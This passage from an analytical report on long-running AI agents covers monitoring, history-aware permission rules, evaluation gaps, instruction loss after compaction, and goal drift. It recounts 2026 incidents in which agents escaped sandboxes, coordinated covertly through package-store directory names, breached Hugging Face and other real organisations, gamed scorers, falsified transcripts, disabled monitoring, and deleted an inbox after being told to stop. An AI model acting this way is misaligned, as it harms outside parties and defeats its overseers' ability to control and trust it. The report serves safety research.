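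"Low-severity" understates the third case, since only the timeout prevented the damage. An ordinary permission rule could also have blocked that command without any information about the rest of the run, so monitoring whole runs doesn't replace checking single actions. The two tasks also seem to need different skills. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that one safety model was better at judging whole runs than the general model it was built from, but worse at judging single steps. A model trained for StepGuard did well at both, so one monitor can be trained to do both.

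This account comes from OpenAI itself and contains few numbers. OpenAI doesn't state how many runs it replayed, how many unwanted actions the safeguards caught, how often they raised false alarms or how long the pause lasted. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access, though that covers only what its monitoring could detect. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises the company for pausing the model and publishing candidly. He also points out that models mostly seem to escape their sandboxes to report finished work, which reveals the escape. OpenAI might never find out about a model that escaped for some other reason.

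### Rules that take history into account

A permission system can also use an agent's history directly. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write such a rule as a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number between 0 and 1

Here A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The number is the probability that the action would break the rule. A separate program, the policy engine, calculates it before the action runs, then allows the action, pauses for approval or a correction, or blocks the action and ends the task.

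An ordinary permission list is a special case that ignores P and Σ. It returns 0 if the agent is allowed to take that kind of action and 1 if it isn't. Instructions in a prompt aren't rules in this sense, because they make a bad action less likely but can't stop it.

Suppose a company grades its data from 0 for public to 4 for secret. One rule that Kaptein and colleagues propose scores any message to an outsider by taking the highest grade of data the agent has read so far and dividing it by 4. If the company requires approval for scores above 0.5, the same email needs approval only if the agent has already read something graded 3 or 4.

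| What the agent has read | Score for the email | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A public price list (grade 0) | 0 | Sent |
| The price list and an internal memo (grade 1) | 0.25 | Sent |
| The price list and customer records (grade 3) | 0.75 | Waits for approval |

A permission list could only allow all three emails or forbid them all. The engine needs to store only the highest grade so far, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history each time.

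Enforcing some rules also requires the shared record. In a bank, an agent on the advisory side might read confidential details of a deal and then pass a task to an agent on the trading side. Each acts within its own permissions, but together they have breached the information barrier that the bank must keep between the two departments.

Even with history included, limiting the risk of each step doesn't limit the total risk. A thousand actions that each score 0.001 would all pass the 0.5 threshold. If the scores were true probabilities and independent, the chance of at least one violation would again be 63 per cent. One of the proposed rules raises the score as the number of steps grows, until it reaches 1 at a fixed maximum number of steps. This caps the accumulated risk but also ends the long run that the operator wanted.

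Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that current systems use the scores as ratings of seriousness, because nobody has enough labelled runs to turn them into measured probabilities. An agent can also write a script and run it as one step, which hides the actions inside unless the surrounding software exposes them. Asking a person to approve every doubtful step doesn't fully solve the problem, because many agents can produce more requests than people can properly review.

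Kaptein and Khan's most fragile assumption is that agents don't plan ways around the rules. In March 2026 they considered this reasonable for the agents of the time but warned that it might not last. By July OpenAI had described a model that worked out how to get past a scanner during a single task. The framework is also untested, as the paper contains no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind.

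### Why short tests miss long-run failures

OpenAI's tests of its model before the internal deployment missed these failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the general problem an "evaluation gap" between test results before release and behaviour in the real world.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a deployed model often handles orders of magnitude more requests than its developer tested, so even tests that resemble real use can miss rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one.

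A statistical rule of thumb is that after n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. To keep the risk of any failure over 10,000 actions to 1 per cent, the failure rate per action has to be about one in a million. To demonstrate that rate, a developer would need around three million test actions without a failure, all typical of real use.

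Developers can reduce this burden by extrapolating from small tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates how likely each test request is to produce a bad response, even when the chance is tiny, and uses these estimates to forecast the worst cases at a larger scale. This helps when real requests resemble the tested ones, but a long run can reach situations that no short test contains.

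OpenAI's model took an hour to find the weakness in its sandbox. A thousand half-hour tests would have given it 500 hours, but none would have let it search for a full hour without stopping. A persistent agent also builds up notes, passwords and changes to its own instructions, none of which are present when a test starts from a clean copy.

Simulating deployment has a similar limitation. In this method, a new model continues a sample of past conversations, and the developer measures how often it misbehaves. The method gave good forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* warns against assuming it would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Past records are least useful for the kind of change OpenAI saw. If earlier models stopped when they reached the sandbox's limits, their records don't show what a model does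 after an hour of trying to get past them.

### Agents that may be impossible to test

Longer and more realistic tests would help with most of these problems, but Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that no safe test may exist for some future agents. The article is about "long-term planning agents", which it defines as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time, according to the host of a Center for AI Policy interview with Michael Cohen.

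Cohen's worry about these agents starts from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn it reward. A very capable system trained this way would be very good at getting reward. People who might switch it off or correct it threaten its future reward, so it would have a reason to escape their control.

Testing whether a particular agent would do this means giving it a real opportunity. A capable enough agent might succeed, and the test would then cause the disaster it was meant to rule out. Testers could fake the opportunity instead, but an agent that recognised the fake would have a reason to behave well until its release. Cohen expects such fakes to work for a while and then fail. Years of good results with agents that can't recognise a test would be no evidence about the first agent that can.

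CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, sets out the authors' proposal that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers knew how to make such agents safe. He accepts that some could be harmless or even "magnificent", but thinks nobody yet knows how to build those.

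The argument doesn't apply to every long-running agent. An assistant that starts every half hour to check the mail may run for years with hardly any planning. In the interview, Cohen described the language models of the time as weak reinforcement learners that got most of their ability from imitating human text. Training a model to pursue difficult goals for days brings it closer to the article's definition, but it doesn't show that the model is trying to maximise reward or would resist being switched off.

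Because testing has limits, OpenAI first gives a new model to a few users, monitors it closely and keeps the ability to pause it. The company can then use any failures to improve its tests before it gives more people access. This worked reasonably well in the July case, where the failures were minor and the company could stop the model. thezvi objects that the method is safe only if the developer finds and fixes the underlying cause of each failure, because more capable models will keep finding new escape routes if it only patches the known ones.

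Limited deployment also depends on the pause working. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 another internal OpenAI model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then paused training for a second time. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the security improvements OpenAI made after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July had proved insufficient.

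People did eventually stop that model. Cohen's argument is about agents that could prevent people from stopping them. For those agents, a limited deployment has the same flaw as a test, because it gives the agent a real opportunity to escape.

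## Do agents keep to their instructions over time?

An operator usually gives an agent a goal and some limits on how to reach it, such as "tidy my inbox, but don't delete anything without asking". On a long run, the agent may break a limit because the instruction has dropped out of the text the model receives or no longer influences the model much. It may also retain the instruction but override it because following it would keep the agent from reaching its goal.

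A reminder can fix the first problem but does little for the second, which requires barriers the agent can't get around and training that makes it stop and ask when it's blocked.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. She had already tried it on a test inbox for weeks, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

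According to her explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces older text with a summary. The agent lost her original instruction in the process. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success with it were no evidence that the agent would keep the instruction in the real one.

Yue's screenshots show that she asked the agent at 6 pm what it was doing and told it three times in the next three minutes to stop. It kept running commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. She had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman reports that Yue lost her entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent binned or archived hundreds of emails.

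The cause is less certain than most retellings suggest. Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she might have missed one and hadn't yet worked that part out. A lost instruction would explain why the agent began without approval, but not why it carried on after three new messages telling it to stop. The messages may have been held until a command finished, or the model may have received them and continued. Her account doesn't show which.

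### How a summary removes a rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, produced the same kind of loss under controlled conditions. Each test session begins with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Many unrelated turns follow, and then a request that would break the rule. The agent receives this request either with the full history H or with a compacted version, C(H). If v is the probability that the agent breaks the rule, the effect of compaction is

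v(C(H)) − v(H)

A program checks the action itself, for example the address on the email, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

With the full history, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke rules 30 per cent of the time, ranging from 0 per cent for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen gave the models no rule, they took the otherwise forbidden action 47 per cent of the time, so one compaction undid well over half of the rule's effect.

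The best evidence that leaving a rule out of an agent's summary causes violations comes from a test on GLM-5.1. The agent broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 had seemed unaffected only because its own summaries keep the rule. When it worked from a summary written by DeepSeek, it broke company rules in 53 per cent of runs.

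The place where the operator states a rule also matters. Chen gave three models the same company rules through different channels.

| Where the agent received the rule | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 0 points |
| Standing instruction from the user | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Output of a tool | 33 points |

Yue seems to have given her instruction as an ordinary message. If she had put it in AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw copies into the system prompt, it should have stayed in context, provided the file was short enough to load in full.

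After compaction, violations rose by 50 points for rules that only the operator could have supplied, such as a spending limit or an approved region for servers. They rose by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models tend to refuse requests that break these general norms anyway because of their training. A safety test that covers only the general norms would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

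Chen made the summaries very short, so the 30 per cent figure isn't an estimate for everyday use. With a limit of 300 words, 88 per cent of summaries included the rule and agents broke it 7 per cent of the time. With a limit of 15 words, 23 per cent included it and agents broke it 28 per cent of the time. But a long run goes through compaction repeatedly, and violations reached 78 per cent after four rounds.

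The remedy is for the harness to store the rules separately and copy them back, word for word, after every compaction. Chen calls this constraint pinning. It eliminated violations for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents still completed 99 per cent of the actions that the rules allowed. Pinning can't protect a limit that nobody has written down, such as one the agent could only infer from how its user works.

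### Rules that fade in plain view

An agent may follow a rule less reliably over time even while the rule remains in its context window. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares rules that require an action with rules that forbid one. As a conversation gets longer, models keep doing what they were told to do, but they increasingly do things they were told not to do, such as using bullet points.

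The paper's preferred explanation is dilution. A model weighs all the text in its window when it writes the next word, so a rule from turn 2 would have less influence at turn 25, after 23 turns of newer text. Another possible explanation is that the model copies its own earlier replies. Each time it follows a rule that requires something, its reply becomes an example to copy later, but following a rule against bullet points leaves no such example. The paper argues that copying can't explain why the forbidden behaviour returns gradually and at different rates in different models, but accepts that it may help keep the required behaviour going.

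This finding matters for agents because many of their safety limits are prohibitions. If it carries over to agents, they should follow "list the emails and wait for my yes" for longer than "don't delete anything". Chen's results don't count against dilution, because GLM-5.1 kept to its rule in an uncompacted history of only 5,900 tokens, while a long run can involve hundreds of thousands.

OpenAI similarly reported in July 2026 that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that a model trained specifically to remember them followed them for longer. The company published no figures. It also didn't say whether the forgotten instructions were still in the context window, so the training could have reduced dilution or taught the model to keep better notes. Either way, developers can reduce this kind of forgetting through training as well as through the harness.

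### Permissions that grow in memory

Memory files protect instructions from compaction, but a note in one can remain after the situation it was written for has passed, or permit more than the user intended.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes two ways in which harmless interactions lead to this. In the first, a user who is busy with one task tells the agent to go ahead without checking, and the agent saves a note not to ask for confirmation before acting, without recording that this applied only to that task. In the second, the note is accurate, but the agent infers a broader rule from it during a later task. Nobody in either case asked for or rewarded unsafe behaviour, so a filter for malicious instructions would find nothing. In the paper's tests, memories of harmless interactions led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to take unsafe actions and Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat on a benchmark.

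Agents can also treat their own records as permission. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), the experimenters added an agent's log of its actions to its history over three rounds, and a model updated the agent's memory from that history. The model created 171 records of permission based only on the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in a control group with neutral text. In most of the resulting failures, the model had recorded a refusal, an order or a request for higher approval as permission.

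The corrupted memory mostly made the agent less useful. The rate of legitimate actions fell by 14.3 percentage points, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points. A single round had no effect, so a short test would have missed the problem.

Agents that write reusable procedures for themselves, often called skills, can also carry unsafe behaviour into new sessions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a benchmark in which all 21 agent configurations tested wrote something unsafe into their skills, and 15 still caused harm in a fresh session. It also covers research in which accumulated harmless experience changed which requests an agent refused.

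Similar cases occur outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 reported failures in interactions between people and agents. In 56, the agent's behaviour had drifted from its role or from what the user currently wanted, and in 44, a permission given for one purpose had been extended to other purposes. A collection of reported failures can't show how often either problem occurs.

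Copying every rule back into the context would make this worse if a stored rule is wrong. It helps to record with each permission who gave it, for which task and until when, and to have the harness check those details before the agent acts. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents with lasting records for a survey, and found that researchers focus more on how agents accumulate and retrieve records than on how to govern, repair or discard them. They call rollback the rarest capability. It undoes a bad record together with whatever the agent derived from it, which is necessary because deleting a mistaken note doesn't correct a later summary that already includes the mistake.

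### Experiments on goal drift

The studies above concern limits, but an agent can also gradually depart from its goal, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced the experiment that later work builds on. An agent manages shares for a fictional firm, and its system prompt tells it either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Each share serves only one of these goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent receives news and emails that favour the other goal, though none orders it to switch.

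To score drift, Arike and colleagues compare two runs. Let φ_b be the share of the available budget that the agent puts into the right stocks without any pressure, and φ_e the share under pressure. Then

drift = φ_b − φ_e

or zero if the result is negative. An agent that goes from 80 per cent to 60 per cent scores 0.2.

With a prompt that only stated the goal, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Adding a few sentences that told the agent this was its only goal and to ignore the other almost eliminated the drift. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague assignment, since a real fund manager would pay some attention to what investors write.

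A harder version of the test told the agent to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. When agents failed, they kept old shares they should have sold more often than they bought new ones they should have avoided.

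To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length. The agent drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction explained little of the drift. When they instead filled the agent's past replies with random text, the agent drifted more as those replies accumulated. This suggests that agents copy their own earlier behaviour. However, most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant, and a repeated token is much easier to ignore than a real conversation, so dilution of the original instruction could still play a part.

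Newer models do far better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran it on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found practically no drift over 30 steps. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the temporary goal had lasted a long time.

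Inheriting drift is a realistic danger for long-running agents, which often continue from text that an earlier session or a different model wrote. Most of these models would appear safe in a test that started each one from a clean history. The models in the experiment received the whole transcript, so the results don't show whether a short handoff note would spread drift in the same way.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The models could just as easily have been copying their past behaviour as defying the operator. Starting a new session after changing an agent's goal would remove the past behaviour it might copy.

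Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room, where inherited drift depended heavily on the setting. The agent was assigned to put insured patients first but faced pressure to treat the sickest first, so drifting meant moving towards what most doctors would consider right. A low drift score shows that an agent obeys its instructions, whether or not those instructions are good.

Together, these findings don't provide a way to predict when a given agent will drift. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues found no general, tested theory of how agents deteriorate over time. They placed only 103 of their 1,547 papers in the category that covers the theory, limits and safety of long runs, even after searching specifically for papers that belonged there.

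### When the agent remembers the limit and overrides it

Better memory wouldn't have stopped the OpenAI model from disguising a login credential, because its comments show that it was clearly aware of the obstacle. In the GitHub case, a clearer prompt might have kept the model from choosing GitHub over Slack, but probably not from spending an hour getting through the sandbox.

A monitor or a locked-down sandbox can stop an agent that ignores its instructions, while a pinned rule works only if the model follows it. OpenAI's repairs reflect this difference, since they didn't rely on memory training alone.

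Solving one of the two problems can also make the other worse. Menon and colleagues point out that a deceptive agent's potential for damage is currently limited because agents can't pursue a goal steadily over a long run, and that agents which resist drift may also resist correction. If a developer trains an agent to keep to its goal despite every distraction, the agent might treat an operator's objection as another distraction. The training has to reward stopping at a limit as well as finishing the task.

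### Does longer training produce longer-range goals?

An agent that overrides a limit to finish its current task is a nuisance and sometimes a danger. It would be much worse if an agent sought power to pursue goals that extend years ahead. Researchers disagree about whether training on longer tasks makes this likely.

Rohin Shah, head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, thinks it is plausible that trained agents would try to take over the world, but he doesn't expect it by default. Speaking for himself in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he accepted that developers might accidentally reward deception during reinforcement learning. But he expects each training attempt to last "a week or a month at most", so the model should learn to get a high score by the end of that period, by cheating if necessary. Taking over the world would help only with much longer-term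 goals.

Interviewer Wiblin's published summary shortens the period to a week at most and presents it as current practice. But in the interview, Shah made a looser guess about what developers would do.

Shah's argument gets weaker as training attempts get longer, even if they never approach a year. Suppose an agent could spend three days gaining access to extra computers, which would start to help on day ten. Training discourages this plan if attempts last a week, because the three days are wasted and the score falls, but reinforces it if they last a month, because the score rises.

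OpenAI's July report gives the other side some support by warning that long-running models may act for "hours, days, or even weeks". If OpenAI trained its own model on attempts of that length, the limit of a week is already out of date, though a limit of a month may not be. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how long its training attempts were, and a model can run for longer than any of them. Shah recorded at least part of the interview before Anthropic revised its safety policy in February, months before OpenAI published its report.

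A stronger objection is that models may generalise. A model that learns to keep trying for a week might keep trying for a year if someone gave it a year-long task, just as people apply habits from school to their careers. Shah grants that he can't rule this out, but says nobody has given a good reason to expect it.

The behavior of OpenAI's model fits his prediction fairly well. Its attempt to retrieve other systems' solutions and its escape from the sandbox both served the task, and OpenAI reported no sign of a plan that extended beyond it. This supports the prediction only modestly, because a model with longer-range goals might also behave this way on a short task. A better test would train otherwise identical models on attempts of different lengths, then check whether those trained on longer attempts give up immediate reward for an advantage after the attempt has ended.

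## How quickly are unattended agents' mistakes noticed?

An operator can stop a bad run or repair what it did only after somebody notices the problem. The detection lag is the time between an unwanted action and its discovery by someone responsible. Among the 2026 incidents with firm dates, this lag ranged from nine days to at least six months.

| Incident | Action | Company discovers it | Those affected hear from the company | Public disclosure | Detection lag |
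|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days |
| Breaches of three organisations (Anthropic) | earliest in April | 24 July | from 27 July | 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest |
| A fourth breach (Anthropic) | January | August | date not given | September | 182–242 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 days |
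| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June, unconfirmed | August, unconfirmed | September, unconfirmed | 23 September or later | one to three months, unconfirmed |

When an exact date is missing, the ranges allow for any day in that month. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the dates for the attack and the breaches. The dates for the tip come from the Philadelphia police, as reported by the news agency AFP in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

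The evidence in the Medicare row is much weaker because The Indian Express doesn't date the access or its discovery. The newspaper reports that OpenAI's agent was meant to summarise public data on medical spending, and that it tried another way in after one route was closed to it. It also reports that Google and Meta have admitted to agents that went beyond their remit. Google's case reportedly dates from May, but the lag can't be calculated without a discovery date.

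Most of the delay came before the incidents were discovered. Anthropic began contacting the three breached organisations three days after it found the breaches, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Notification took longer for the police tip, at nine days after discovery. Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, though the full interval from tip to notice was 81 days.

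### How the agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The OpenAI agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to break in. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

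The most detailed account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to produce it. They read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated, but the agents all installed software from the same package store, Artifactory. Any agent could create a directory there, and the others could see its name, so the agents wrote messages as directory names. They began each name with "zz" so that it would appear at the top, because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order. To share a file, an agent cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each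 piece as a separate entry.

One agent, stuck on an impossible task, started the main board on the evening of 8 July to ask for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

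Agents on the board soon divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total during its active periods, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might teach the group something. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part.

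### What the agents were after

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the forged flags would have passed.

The agents therefore spent days looking for a way to fool a check that didn't exist. They tried to swap the target software for an easier version, alter their own transcripts and learn how the scorer worked. They also searched for Hugging Face passwords, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. METR infers that understanding the scorer was a stronger motive than stealing answers, because many agents were already sure their task had no answer.

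OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as cheating by finding the solutions online. METR's account fits the messages better, because agents that could already produce every flag had little need to look up the solutions. More importantly, in both accounts the agents attacked for the sake of the test, and neither describes a separate goal, such as money or escape.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next morning an agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers expose their passwords while processing it. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. By afternoon they were running their own commands on the servers, and in under 13 hours they went from access to one machine to administrator access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private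 code repositories.

About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group.

METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for this account because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The model made errors that the investigators caught only later, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could in principle have lied. The counts of messages and agents are fairly reliable. The account of the agents' motives depends more on the model's sympathetic interpretation, although the agents stated their aims openly and often.

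### The warnings before the attack

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner than OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they first ran commands on its servers, and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

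OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, where agents had gained control of more machines. This activity played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but while investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these passwords after its own investigation, which led the companies to realise on 20 July that they might be looking at the same incident.

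OpenAI had seen related behaviour well before that:

- Agents had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory since 12 May. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
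- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked Artifactory out, responders found that agents had given themselves administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the system, closed the weakness and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight on 8 July.

The nine-day lag in the table depends on what counts as discovery. OpenAI took 69 days from the first note in May to grasp what the agents' communication could lead to. If one team's observation on 26 May counts as discovery, the lag was only two weeks, but that observation did little good. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't appreciate that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

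Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signals and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Staff let the run continue after an alert in June. The fixes OpenAI lists for early July closed holes the agents had used, but none dealt with why the agents were looking for holes.

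OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning to cover training and tests. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying action and to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. It believes this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the attack. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but the company built the system after learning what to look for. A fast alert also helps only if the shutdown works, which it didn't in the 20 September escape.

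### Breaches that nobody had noticed

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents on 23 July, only after OpenAI's announcement. It found three by the end of the next day and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three came from hacking exercises that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

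In the most damaging case, the made-up target company had the same name as a real website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the system was real.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used passwords captured there to get further into the company's systems. Another model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

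PyPI's automatic defences removed the malicious package after about an hour but had no way to notify Anthropic, which learned of it only through its own review. Anthropic had reached two of the three breached organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its fast first scan had missed. The set included a January breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic had described the other cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September, in a longer assessment, it had concluded that the models were also reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

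Anthropic's October report covers smaller incidents. Anthropic's models used basic coding flaws to run commands, submitted forms they shouldn't have, avoided fees or access requirements, and used short web addresses to get around other limits. In a test where a model interacted with randomly chosen websites, it sent police a false tip in a murder case. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to remember a man in the area who matched a description, and left the name and contact fields empty, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian account of Bloomberg's reporting. Agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

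Anthropic says these incidents had minimal effect, and the details support that. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. But a spam filter doesn't alert the sender, so the filtering that prevented harm also hid the incident. Anthropic has switched off internet access for Claude in internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

In October OpenAI also disclosed that agents had disabled alerts or monitoring during engineering work, although its researchers gave this a less alarming reading.

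### Why discovery takes so long

Most of the evidence for these incidents was in stored logs that nobody was assigned to read. Anthropic's three breaches are the clearest example. The transcripts of the earliest breach were up to 16 weeks old when the search began, which took about a day. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have watched the runs live or reviewed the logs more thoroughly. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning before July, but focused on employees' use of agents for coding and much less on research and tests.

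Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. The January breach supports her argument, since a deliberate search failed to find it. The other three breaches suggest a problem that is easier to fix, because Anthropic already had the means to find them and hadn't used it.

The harm also tends to happen on computers that don't belong to the agent's operator. An operator's alarms protect its own systems, which is why OpenAI's decisive alert concerned its own network even though the more serious intrusion was at Hugging Face. The victim may see the damage but be unable to tell whose agent caused it, or may mistake it for ordinary spam or hacking. People notice sooner when an agent deals with them directly, as an open-source maintainer did when an agent pressured him.

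Many of the agents' steps look normal. Agents install packages all day, and creating a directory in a package store raises no suspicion. Even a break-in is expected in a hacking exercise, so whether it is an incident depends on who owns the target, which the command may not show. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that monitors are likely to miss slow, persistent attempts, coordination that is visible only across the whole group, and permitted tools used in unintended ways. He would treat it as a warning sign when an agent is refused and then tries another route. In the Medicare case, that rule would have flagged the agent at its second attempt.

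Arora adds that agents may edit their own logs. METR found that at least 20 per cent of those in the Hugging Face investigation expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent managed to falsify something, usually by making a command appear to return a different result. Arora overstates this finding by saying that about one in five had tried to edit their logs. The falsifications were small, obvious tests, and the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not human investigators. Still, a log that an agent can alter is poor evidence about that agent, whatever its reason for altering it.

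### What it costs to search old logs

METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to analyse its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages of findings that people then had to check.

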